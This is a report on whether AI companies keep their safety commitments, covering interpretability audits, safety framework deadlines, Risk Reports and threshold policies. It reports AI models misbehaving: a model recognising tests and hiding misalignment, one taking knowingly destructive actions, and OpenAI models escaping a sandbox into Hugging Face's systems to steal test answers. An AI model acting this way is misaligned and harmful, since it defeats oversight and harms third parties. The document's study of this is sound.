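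More planted flaws would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't show how well the auditors do on natural ones. Finding 15 natural flaws would mean finding 75% of them in a model that has 20, but only 15% in a model that has 100. The auditors would write the same report in both cases because they don't know the total.

The detection rate for planted flaws applies to natural flaws only if both are about equally easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted flaws may be easier to find, since narrow training tends to change a small and recognizable part of a model's internals. Some natural flaws, though, may be obvious and so easier to find, whereas AuditBench models were trained not to disclose their planted flaws.

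The method ecologists usually use to count animals helps a little here. Suppose one team finds 10 natural flaws, another finds 12, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found 60% of the first team's flaws. If it also found 60% of all flaws, the total is 12 ÷ 0.6, or 20, and the teams together found 16 of them, or 80%. But this assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. If the model has another 20 flaws that neither team's tools can detect, the lists and the 80% estimate stay the same, but the true share is 40%. The calculation leaves out these hidden flaws, which are the ones that matter most for safety.

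A detection rate also means little without the number of false alarms, because an auditor who flags every possible problem will catch all the real ones. Suppose an auditor checks a model for 1,000 possible problems, of which 20 are real, and finds 15 of the real ones. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, it raises 49 false alarms, and only 15 of its 64 warnings, or 23%, are correct. Engineers who had to investigate all 64 might soon stop taking the warnings seriously.

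AuditBench did not penalize false alarms. The agent could make ten guesses about each model, and it succeeded if any of them was right. False alarms still disrupted the investigations. One interpretability tool changed models' activations to make them more honest, but this often produced confessions to faults the models did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%, well below what it achieved with chat alone.

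### Do researchers expect interpretability to become reliable?

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. He now thinks this most ambitious vision is "probably dead", as his interviewer Robert Wiblin put it. In late 2025 his team announced that it had moved to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team picks a safety problem, finds a task on today's models that measures progress, and tries the simplest methods first.

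Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives its reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, mainly by making them reconstruct activations more accurately, and learned little about whether they were useful. When it tested them on practical tasks, the results were mixed. The team had expected detectors based on the autoencoders' features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Nanda (2025) says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that simpler tools beat them when researchers already know what they are looking for.

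His favourite example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized that some of the company's tests were tests, and so showed no misalignment on them. Researchers compared its activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Their very partial understanding of the model was enough to repair the test.

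This example is encouraging for the 2027 goal because it suggests that Anthropic can detect problems without fully understanding a model. Nanda's doubts are mainly about the word "reliably". He had already argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that interpretability should be one of several imperfect safeguards. He wrote the post partly in reply to Amodei, but later added that Amodei had not explicitly claimed that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, which was the strongest claim he was attacking.

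Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares full understanding to using a debugger instead of guessing the cause of a software fault from clues. He argues that researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working on future models. He also points to progress since 2022, when researchers needed more than two dozen large components to explain one simple behaviour in a language model. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller components, though in models trained specially to be easy to interpret.

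Gao writes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding he and his colleagues can devise, and that full understanding may be impossible. He hopes, among other things, for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018. That would be a scientific achievement, but it would not let Anthropic detect most problems in its 2027 models. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* expresses more confidence that researchers can build the necessary tools in time, though Goodfire, as an interpretability company, has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

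Automation is probably the best reason not to rule out success by the end of 2027. AI agents already run many of the experiments at leading companies, and they can improve quickly on tasks like an auditing test with a known answer. But they could get better at finding planted flaws without getting better at finding natural ones. Google DeepMind similarly warns that a lie detector that catches only a model's explicit decisions to lie would do very well on a test full of such decisions but fail against a more strategic liar.

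### What Anthropic reported in 2026

Anthropic does not seem to have published a verdict on the 2027 goal or a measure of progress toward it. Its October 2026 roadmap does not list the goal, but it says that interpretability has become "an important part" of how the company assesses alignment. It also says that all recent system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with new models, include evidence from interpretability.

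That is a change from February, when Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had "experimented with" interpretability methods as practical tools. By June, it was using them to support one of its main findings about Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and Anthropic wrote that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This is useful because a model that knowingly breaks a rule may need a different remedy from one that misunderstands it. These statements show that Anthropic uses interpretability more, but they don't show what share of problems the methods find.

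### Three ways to judge the goal

The easiest test would be whether interpretability regularly adds something that behavioural testing misses. Anthropic set a similar standard in a roadmap goal, since retired, that called for "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It would probably pass, because NLAs detected suspicion that Opus 4.6 did not express, and the Mythos 5 analysis added evidence about the model's knowledge. But a tool can add something to every audit and still miss most problems, so passing this test would not be enough to meet the goal as Amodei wrote it.

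A planted-flaw test would be closer to his wording. Outsiders would plant at least 20 varied flaws in copies of a leading 2027 model, confirm that each was present, and mix in some copies without flaws. Auditors with interpretability tools would have to find enough of the flaws that the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate was entirely above 50%, which takes at least 15 out of 20. They would also have to beat equally well-funded auditors who used only behavioural methods, and wrongly report flaws in no more than, say, one in ten of the clean copies. On present evidence, Anthropic would fail. The best AuditBench result, 58.0%, came from a tool that doesn't use a model's internals, and NLAs found the 2025 motive in at most 15% of attempts.

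The hardest test would use natural problems. Before releasing a model, Anthropic would give an outside body a sealed list of the problems its interpretability tools had found. A year later, judges would compare the list with every serious problem that anyone had confirmed in the model. To pass, the list would have to include more than half of them. Nobody could score this today, because Anthropic has not published such lists. The Opus 4.6 cases are not promising, since researchers usually noticed the behaviour first and used interpretability to explain it. The test would also miss any flaw that stayed hidden for the whole year, and for a model released in late 2027, judges would not have a result until late 2028. The planted-flaw test is therefore the best of the three for judging the goal on time, but passing it would not prove that the auditors had found most of the natural problems too.

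## Do companies deliver promised safety policies and reports on time?

Safety policies and reports are deliverables, so delays are hard to excuse. Yet only nine of the sixteen companies that promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework had finished one by the Paris summit. A tenth, xAI, had a draft.

### Who met the Seoul deadline?

The companies had almost nine months between signing on 21 May 2024 and the opening of the summit on 10 February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks before they signed. Naver, a South Korean internet company, published its framework in June 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 published theirs in early February 2025, and xAI released a draft on the day the summit opened.

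The other six were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed the published frameworks ten months after the deadline and included none from these six. One or two of them may have thought another document was enough, but METR didn't count it.

The total depends on what a framework must contain to count. The signatories agreed to state their risk limits and promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stayed above them. METR found no capability thresholds in Naver's policy or in Cohere's, which focuses more on harms such as insecure code and discrimination than on catastrophes. Amazon had conditions for halting a release but none for halting development.

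| What counts as publishing on time | Companies | Share of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Any framework, including a draft | 10 | 63% |
| A finished framework | 9 | 56% |
| A finished framework with capability thresholds | 7 | 44% |
| The same, with conditions for halting both release and development | 6 | 38% |

The last two rows are approximate. METR described the versions in force in December 2025, and some companies had revised theirs since the summit. The Seoul text, as AGORA records it, also lets companies define thresholds by estimates of risk or by the safeguards in place, so a policy without capability thresholds doesn't necessarily break the promise. However, the count of six may be too high. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks the Seoul commitments, concluded nine days after the deadline that most signatories had not met every component. Meta, one of the six, was among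 those it named.

Nine out of sixteen also slightly overstates how well the companies kept their promises, because three of the nine had finished their frameworks before they promised anything. Of the thirteen that still had a framework to write, six published a finished one on time, one published a draft and six published nothing.

The companies that published nothing had signed a promise to publish by a certain summit, and the promise had no exception for companies that fell behind. They could reply that the commitments cover only frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and that they don't build any. This may well be true of some of them, but Cohere, G42 and Naver published something even though they were not obviously closer to the frontier.

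The deadline probably did some good. Of the six companies that wrote a framework after signing and finished on time, five finished within about a week of the summit, and it's hard to believe that they would all have chosen that week anyway. Some may have had a text ready earlier and held it until then. Still, the clustering is better evidence than a company's own testimony that a public date can speed up safety work.

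### xAI's two deadlines

xAI's draft arrived just in time for Seoul, if a company that publishes on the opening day has published "by" the summit. The UK government had described the promise as one to publish "ahead of" it, which would make xAI a day late, but nothing important depends on that. The bigger problem was the draft itself. It applied only to unspecified future models that xAI was not yet developing, so it placed no limits on the models that people were using.

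In the draft, xAI set itself a second deadline, saying it would release a revised version within three months, by 10 May 2025. It missed that deadline. xAI released a new flagship model, Grok 4, in July and the fuller framework in August.

xAI missed its own deadline by about three months. If a draft doesn't count, it also missed the Seoul deadline, by about six months. Missing its own deadline damages its reputation more. At Seoul, xAI was a young company agreeing to a date that governments had proposed to everyone, but in February 2025 it chose the date itself, when it already had a draft and a good idea of what was missing.

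The August version had numerical thresholds, including one for honesty, but xAI described them, in a passage that METR quotes, as thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". A reader who checked only whether a finished document existed would record the promise as kept six months late and miss that xAI had left itself free to ignore the contents.

### When is a framework in use?

When Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, it aimed to have it fully implemented by early 2025. In February 2025, it published a revised version and said it had built the framework into its procedures for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. If that is right, Google DeepMind met its goal. But the company assessed its own progress, and the goal did not include a test for whether the framework was "fully implemented".

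Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave outsiders a reason to doubt that the company had put its Frontier Safety Framework into practice. Google released the model in late March 2025, calling it experimental, without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. A short card came about three weeks later and did not discuss the framework. Google added results from tests under the framework in late April, a month after the public began using the model.

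Google may have run all the necessary tests before the release and only been slow to write them up. That would be a lapse in openness rather than safety, but outsiders couldn't tell which it was at the time. The card is also hard to call strictly late, because Google and the other signatories agreed at Seoul to report publicly on what their models can do and where people should not use them, but didn't say how soon after a release. The "experimental" label loosened the obligation further, since Google could argue that the real release was yet to come. A promise to publish the card by the day the public can first use a model would have closed both gaps.

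### The lapses that Anthropic reported

Anthropic has disclosed more than its rivals about where it broke its own rules. In October 2024 it listed four shortfalls in the first year of its scaling policy. It finished some evaluations three days late, which was probably the least important of the four. It also replaced the policy's placeholder tests of a model's ability to act autonomously without updating the policy. Some evaluations left out basic ways to get the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts, so the model might have been more capable than it looked. Finally, the policy required a safety margin so that Anthropic would have warning well before a model had a dangerous ability, and in one area the tests were not designed to provide that margin.

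Anthropic judged that all four cases posed minimal risk, which seems reasonable for the models of 2024. It responded to the weak testing methods by changing its practice and starting to track the gaps. In the other three cases, it changed or clarified the policy. It doubled the interval between evaluations, resolved the ambiguity about the placeholder tests, and replaced the required margin with informal estimates because it could not yet predict capabilities well enough. There is a sensible argument for each change, but Anthropic's record looks better when scored against the new policy than against the old one.

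In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a much more serious lapse, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic had introduced ASL-3 filters against biological weapons requests in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A software setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so nobody reviewed the dangerous requests.

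Anthropic's policy allowed lighter safeguards for sufficiently trusted users, as long as it had access controls and monitoring instead. The contractors do not seem to have qualified. Outside vendors had vetted them, often without screening that could have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers the safeguards were meant for, and the monitoring was off.

The gap seems to have done little harm. Anthropic used a model to search every message people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic wrote that discovering the gap made it more likely that similar problems remained undiscovered.

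A tracker that marked the safeguards "in place, May 2025" would have been wrong, and no outsider could have known for eleven months. Verdicts on safety deliverables therefore have to stay open to correction, even when the company seems to have delivered on time.

Self-reporting also makes honest companies look worse. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards, which could mean that the rivals have fewer gaps, have not looked for them, or have not disclosed them. Anthropic's list is probably incomplete as well. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires Anthropic to tell its board about a substantiated violation that poses a material safety risk, but only permits it to tell the public. However, the company must describe noteworthy departures from its stated safeguards in its regular Risk Reports, where it disclosed the missing filters.

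### Are the Risk Reports on schedule?

A Risk Report is Anthropic's assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models and whether the models' benefits justify those risks. Since version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic has promised to publish one every three to six months. This kind of promise is useful for judging a company because it falls due at least twice a year, and the first result can be checked before 2027.

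| Risk Report | Allowed period | Published |
|---|---|---|
| First | None, since it began the series | February 2026 |
| Second | 24 May to 24 August 2026 | 14 August 2026 |
| Third | 14 November 2026 to 14 February 2027 | Apparently not yet, as of early December 2026 |

Anthropic published the second report 171 days after 24 February, ten days before the limit it had set itself. A two-week delay would have made it late, so forecasters should not assume that the third report is certain to be on time.

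Five weeks before the second report, Anthropic made the schedule easier to keep. Until July 2026, a report had to describe the company's models as they stood at publication. Version 3.4 allowed a report to describe them as of a coverage date up to 30 days earlier, and Anthropic chose 15 July, exactly 30 days before it published. The company said it wanted the reports to be thorough and did not want to add last-minute developments in a hurry. This is reasonable, since a 186-page report takes time to check, but it means a new model can wait seven months for its first Risk Report, even with reports six months apart. If Anthropic began using a model on 16 July 2026 and published its next report on the last permitted day, the report would come 213 days later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarks that a month-old picture would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems quite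 out of date.

Anthropic covers part of this gap with extra reports on individual models. When it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analyzed, it must publish an analysis. For a model that it uses only internally, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination.

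The deadline may also have lowered the report's quality. Anthropic asked an instance of its model Claude Mythos 5, with access to internal documents and messages, to review a draft of the August section on misaligned models. Its review called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic accepted the criticism and wrote that the point would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time. It still had ten days before the deadline, though the changes may have needed longer. The example shows how a firm date can push a company to publish a report it knows it could improve.

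Punctuality is also weak evidence of accuracy. The February report was the first in the series and was not late, yet Anthropic had overlooked the contractor platforms entirely. In August, the company revised its estimate of the biological and chemical weapons risk its models had posed in February, raising it from "very low" to "low".

Outside reviews took longer. METR published its review of one section of the February report on 8 May, more than ten weeks after the policy took effect. For the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out after 67 days, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out after 83. The R&D review agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an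 early warning threshold. Under its policy, Anthropic asks reviewers in a full external review to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, but these reviews were not late by that rule because each covered only one section. Still, for nearly three months, readers of the August report had only Anthropic's own assessment of how close its models were to automating AI research.

### How well do companies keep promises without a date?

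Most voluntary safety promises have no deadline. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting the models' limits. Apple joined in July 2024. The companies agreed to start immediately, but nobody set up a way to check whether they kept the commitments.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether companies had kept their commitments by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments' wording. For instance, the promise to prioritize research on social risks became four questions, including whether the company advances AI safety research. A company got a point for a question only if its own public documents showed that it had taken the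 action.

The average score was 53%, or 52% in another version of the paper. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average there was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

The low security scores probably understate what the companies do. A company with good defences has reason not to describe them, and only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting. Several of the eleven companies that scored zero on security, such as Adobe and Salesforce, are also not mainly model developers, so they may have had few weights to protect. With three security questions for each of sixteen companies, an average of 17% is about 8 of 48 points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all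 8 between them, so those five averaged about 53%, the same as the average across all the commitments.

Other scores may be too high. A single good paper could show that a company advances safety research, however few people it has working on the subject. Wang and colleagues also excluded leaks and press reports, so that every company would be judged on what it chose to disclose. This was fair to the companies, but it meant that Fortune's reporting on the computing power OpenAI withheld from its superalignment team could not lower OpenAI's score. For the same reason, Anthropic's missing filters would not have lowered its score before Anthropic announced them.

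Early signatories scored higher than late ones, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places. The members are also among the largest AI developers, with more staff to do safety work and more reason to write about it. Some would have tested their models and published the results without any promise to the White House. The scores therefore don't show that having more time, or belonging to the group, makes companies keep their promises.

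Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making commitments, saying what they did for each one and what they changed because of it, to separate the effect of a promise from what a company would have done anyway. Some companies already do part of this. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) came out three days before the Paris summit, and Anthropic keeps a public page on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments. OpenAI's main evidence on severe risks was a framework from December 2023, five months before it signed at Seoul, so the Seoul promise can't have prompted it.

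## What happens when a model reaches a threshold in a company's scaling policy?

Under a threshold commitment, faster progress leaves a company less time to prepare. Suppose a company promises to have a safeguard ready before its models can complete tasks eight times as long as they can now, which is three doublings. If task length doubles every six months, the company has 18 months. If it doubles every four months, the company has 12. A safeguard that takes 15 months to build would be three months early in the first case and three months late in the second.

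A threshold makes the safeguard due when people need it, while a fixed date can come too late. If a company promised the safeguard in 15 months and its models became dangerous after 12, it could keep its promise and still leave people without it for three months. With a threshold, a company that isn't ready has to stop and wait. Waiting is expensive, so the company has a reason to start early.

A company that sets a threshold in its scaling policy usually also decides whether a model has crossed it, what the policy then requires, and whether to keep that requirement. The company can follow the requirement, reinterpret it so that it doesn't apply, revise it before a model reaches the threshold, or ignore it.

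### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

In its first scaling policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It also promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained any model that needed ASL-3, so that it would always know the next set of rules in advance. It withdrew this promise in version 2.0, in October 2024, when ASL-4 was still largely undefined.

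Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its new model wasn't dangerous, according to Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of version 3.0 of the company's scaling policy. It had not shown that the model was dangerous, and nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The company had followed its rule cautiously, at least for the filters.

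The security half of ASL-3 is less clear. Eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky says some people had understood the standard to cover even technical employees with authorized access to the model's weights. He thinks meeting that standard was unrealistic in the time available.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy, in February 2026, removed the language that implied a pause. It also turned the hardest security tier into a recommendation for the whole industry. This tier, roughly Security Level 4 on RAND's scale, is meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic wrote of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", arguing that if careful companies paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections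 would set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

Anthropic also replaced two thresholds for automated AI research with one. The lower of the old thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model had reached it, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. A model would presumably reach the lower old threshold first, so the change probably delays the strictest requirements as well as loosening them.

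Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, and it still commits to ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. It replaced the pause with Risk Reports and a roadmap of goals with target dates.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023, and he thinks Anthropic's policy did some good. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic had to make its models resist jailbreaks by people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized a new kind of filter largely because of the policy. Engineers then had to build the filters into Anthropic's products and keep the filters cheap to run, while other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Anthropic also had to decide who deserved an exemption and make sure that partners selling its models ran the same filters.

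Many of the people needed for this work had other priorities. Karnofsky believes that a public goal, backed by the company's leaders, made them cooperate, and that Anthropic wouldn't have reached the same level of protection without something like the policy. He is an insider defending a project he worked on, but he explains how the policy changed people's work and admits he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

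Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next level within two years, but Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect them from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much. Staff therefore knew that declaring a threshold crossed could badly damage the company. Gallagher, who writes about the Midas Project's findings in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Karnofsky on the "enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

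A simple model shows how this pressure works. Suppose a company thinks there is a probability *q* that its model has crossed a threshold. Declaring a crossing costs it *C*, and failing to declare a real one costs it *L*, through harm it cares about or damage to its reputation. The company will prefer to declare a crossing only if

*q* > *C*/*L*.

If *L* is 10 and the safeguard costs 1, a 10% chance is enough for the company to act. If the company has to pause and the pause costs 8, it will wait until it is 80% sure. This could explain why Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution, since its safeguards were nearly ready, and why Karnofsky worried about the next level, for which Anthropic had nothing ready.

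Version 3.0 deals with the problem by lowering *C*. Anthropic could instead have kept the pause and let someone else estimate *q*. Karnofsky's incentive argument supports this option just as well, because it shows that a company shouldn't judge its own thresholds when so much depends on the answer. He objects that outside review is still experimental and that reviewers who are both expert and independent are hard to find. He also argues against a fixed promise to pause, because a company would have to stop when it could no longer show that its model was safe, possibly long before it could convince anyone else that the model was dangerous. Rivals would carry on, and the pause could look like a false alarm.

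### Was the old pause a real commitment?

A footnote in Anthropic's old policy let the company loosen its restrictions in some circumstances. According to GovAI, the first version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer were about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it if another company was passing one of the thresholds, or about to, without equivalent safeguards. GovAI concludes that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle.

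OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar clause, which lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lower safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

The second version of Anthropic's policy had an escape clause but kept strong safeguards as the default. Anthropic said that if it used the clause, it would invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate, so it would have had to explain itself at least to the authorities. Version 3.0 makes weaker safeguards the default, and Anthropic promises the stronger ones only if its rivals adopt them or it has a clear lead.

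Researchers at GovAI disliked the new policy at first, mainly because they thought dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They prefer an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it won't keep, and they value the new reports. But they fault Anthropic for letting people believe the pause was binding, and worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

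Mowshowitz is much more critical. He writes that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic now has to make a "strong argument" that its models are safe, but it also decides whether the argument is strong enough to count as one, and he thinks a company can always convince itself if enough depends on it. He adds that Anthropic no longer has a process to ensure it could pause if it wanted to.

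This last objection holds even if Anthropic's leaders have the best intentions. A company that expects never to stop may sign contracts and raise money on that assumption, and then find that it can't afford to stop when its leaders think it should. Karnofsky would presumably reply that the old policy hadn't solved this problem either. He may be right, but then the sensible response would have been to prepare better for a pause.

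Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect, so the timing doesn't suggest a last-minute attempt to get out of the commitment. But he also considered the change urgent, because the existing thresholds were already affecting the company's planning. Anthropic revised its promise when keeping it began to look burdensome, which is when outsiders most needed the company to keep it.

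### Three disputed releases

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its framework. The framework's requirements for this level include safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company. These are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively or sabotaging research. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California law by releasing the model without these safeguards.

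OpenAI replied that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction. It called its own wording "ambiguous" in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) and promised to clarify it. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, a spokesperson said that the model had completed the full testing process without showing this autonomy, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

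The framework's text gives OpenAI some support. The entry for High cybersecurity includes the phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", but in the column that describes the risks. The column that lists the safeguards has no such condition. The framework also lists a lack of autonomy as one of the arguments OpenAI can use to show that a misaligned model couldn't cause severe harm. That suggests OpenAI should have made this argument as part of meeting the requirement, instead of using it to avoid the requirement.

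OpenAI would have found the argument hard to support, because it admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. OpenAI also used two standards of proof. It treated the model as dangerous in cybersecurity because it could not rule out the danger, but treated the model as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy.

Google's framework calls for new risk tests when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new risk tests, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the tests of that model still applied. Google later said that it had run further tests and that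 they confirmed the update was safe to release.

A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on this newer model, which is plausible but unproven. Part of the jump could also have come from letting the model reason for longer, and a high score on puzzles doesn't show that a model has become more dangerous. Still, Google had chosen performance as the trigger for new tests, and performance had increased a lot, whatever the cause. Google may well have done the tests, but outsiders had to rely on its own statements.

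xAI had set a much clearer limit. In August 2025 it said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, an honesty test. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. The rule as Gallagher describes it has no exception for coding models, and she argues that dishonesty is, if anything, more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding agents do.

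A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance could move such a score by about three percentage points either way, so a result of 49% would not show that the true rate was below 50%. A precise limit makes violations easy to see, but it also lets a company work out the smallest improvement that would meet it.

### OpenAI's pause in 2026

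In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Several experts said the models seemed to have reached Critical, the higher danger level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

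Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, agreed, based on a plain reading, but pointed out that one definition of Critical requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", which the models might not have done. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had reached Critical. It later said it had rated one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the time to harden its research systems and expand its monitoring. OpenAI presented the pause as a response to the incident and did not say that a model had crossed the Critical threshold.

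The threshold became relevant on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this may have been the first time a leading company committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

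OpenAI estimated that the monitoring in its new safeguards took about 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after its first warning.

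Whether this satisfied the framework depends on what "halt further development" means. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the meantime, it continued the Astra work that met its new controls. OpenAI could argue that these controls were the standards the framework called for, so only work that failed them had to stop. But if a company can end a halt by writing new standards on the day the halt begins, the promise to halt means little. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues made a similar complaint a year earlier in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025).

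OpenAI's own figures also show how little the restrictions reduced its total training activity. In the week after 7 August, the computing power devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI calculated that the increase made up for about 85% of the fall. If *A* is the computing power that Astra-class models had been using and *B* is what the others had been using, then

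0.172*B* ≈ 0.85 × 0.592*A*,

so *B* was about 2.9 times *A*. Astra-class models had therefore been using roughly a quarter of the total, and the total fell by only about 2%. The figures cover one week and only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analyzed. They also leave out the earlier two-week pause, when computing for this kind of training fell sharply.

The restrictions still had some value because they applied to the model OpenAI considered most dangerous. But researchers used the spare chips to train and test other models, which may eventually reach the same threshold. A pause that covers one model mainly changes which model a company works on. The company also gives up less than it would in a general pause, so a one-model pause is easier to repeat but is weaker evidence of the company's resolve.

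### Which rules did companies follow?

| Case | What the company did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: define ASL-4 in advance | Withdrew the promise in October 2024 | Revised before the threshold |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards | Activated them as a precaution in May 2025, after narrowing the security standard | Followed, with gaps |
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards | Dropped the implied pause in February 2026 | Revised before the threshold |
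| OpenAI: misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Said they applied only to models with long-range autonomy | Reinterpreted |
| Google: new tests for Deep Think | First relied on tests of Gemini 3 Pro, then said it had run more | Reinterpreted |
| xAI: 50% limit on dishonesty | Released a model that scored 71.9% | Ignored |
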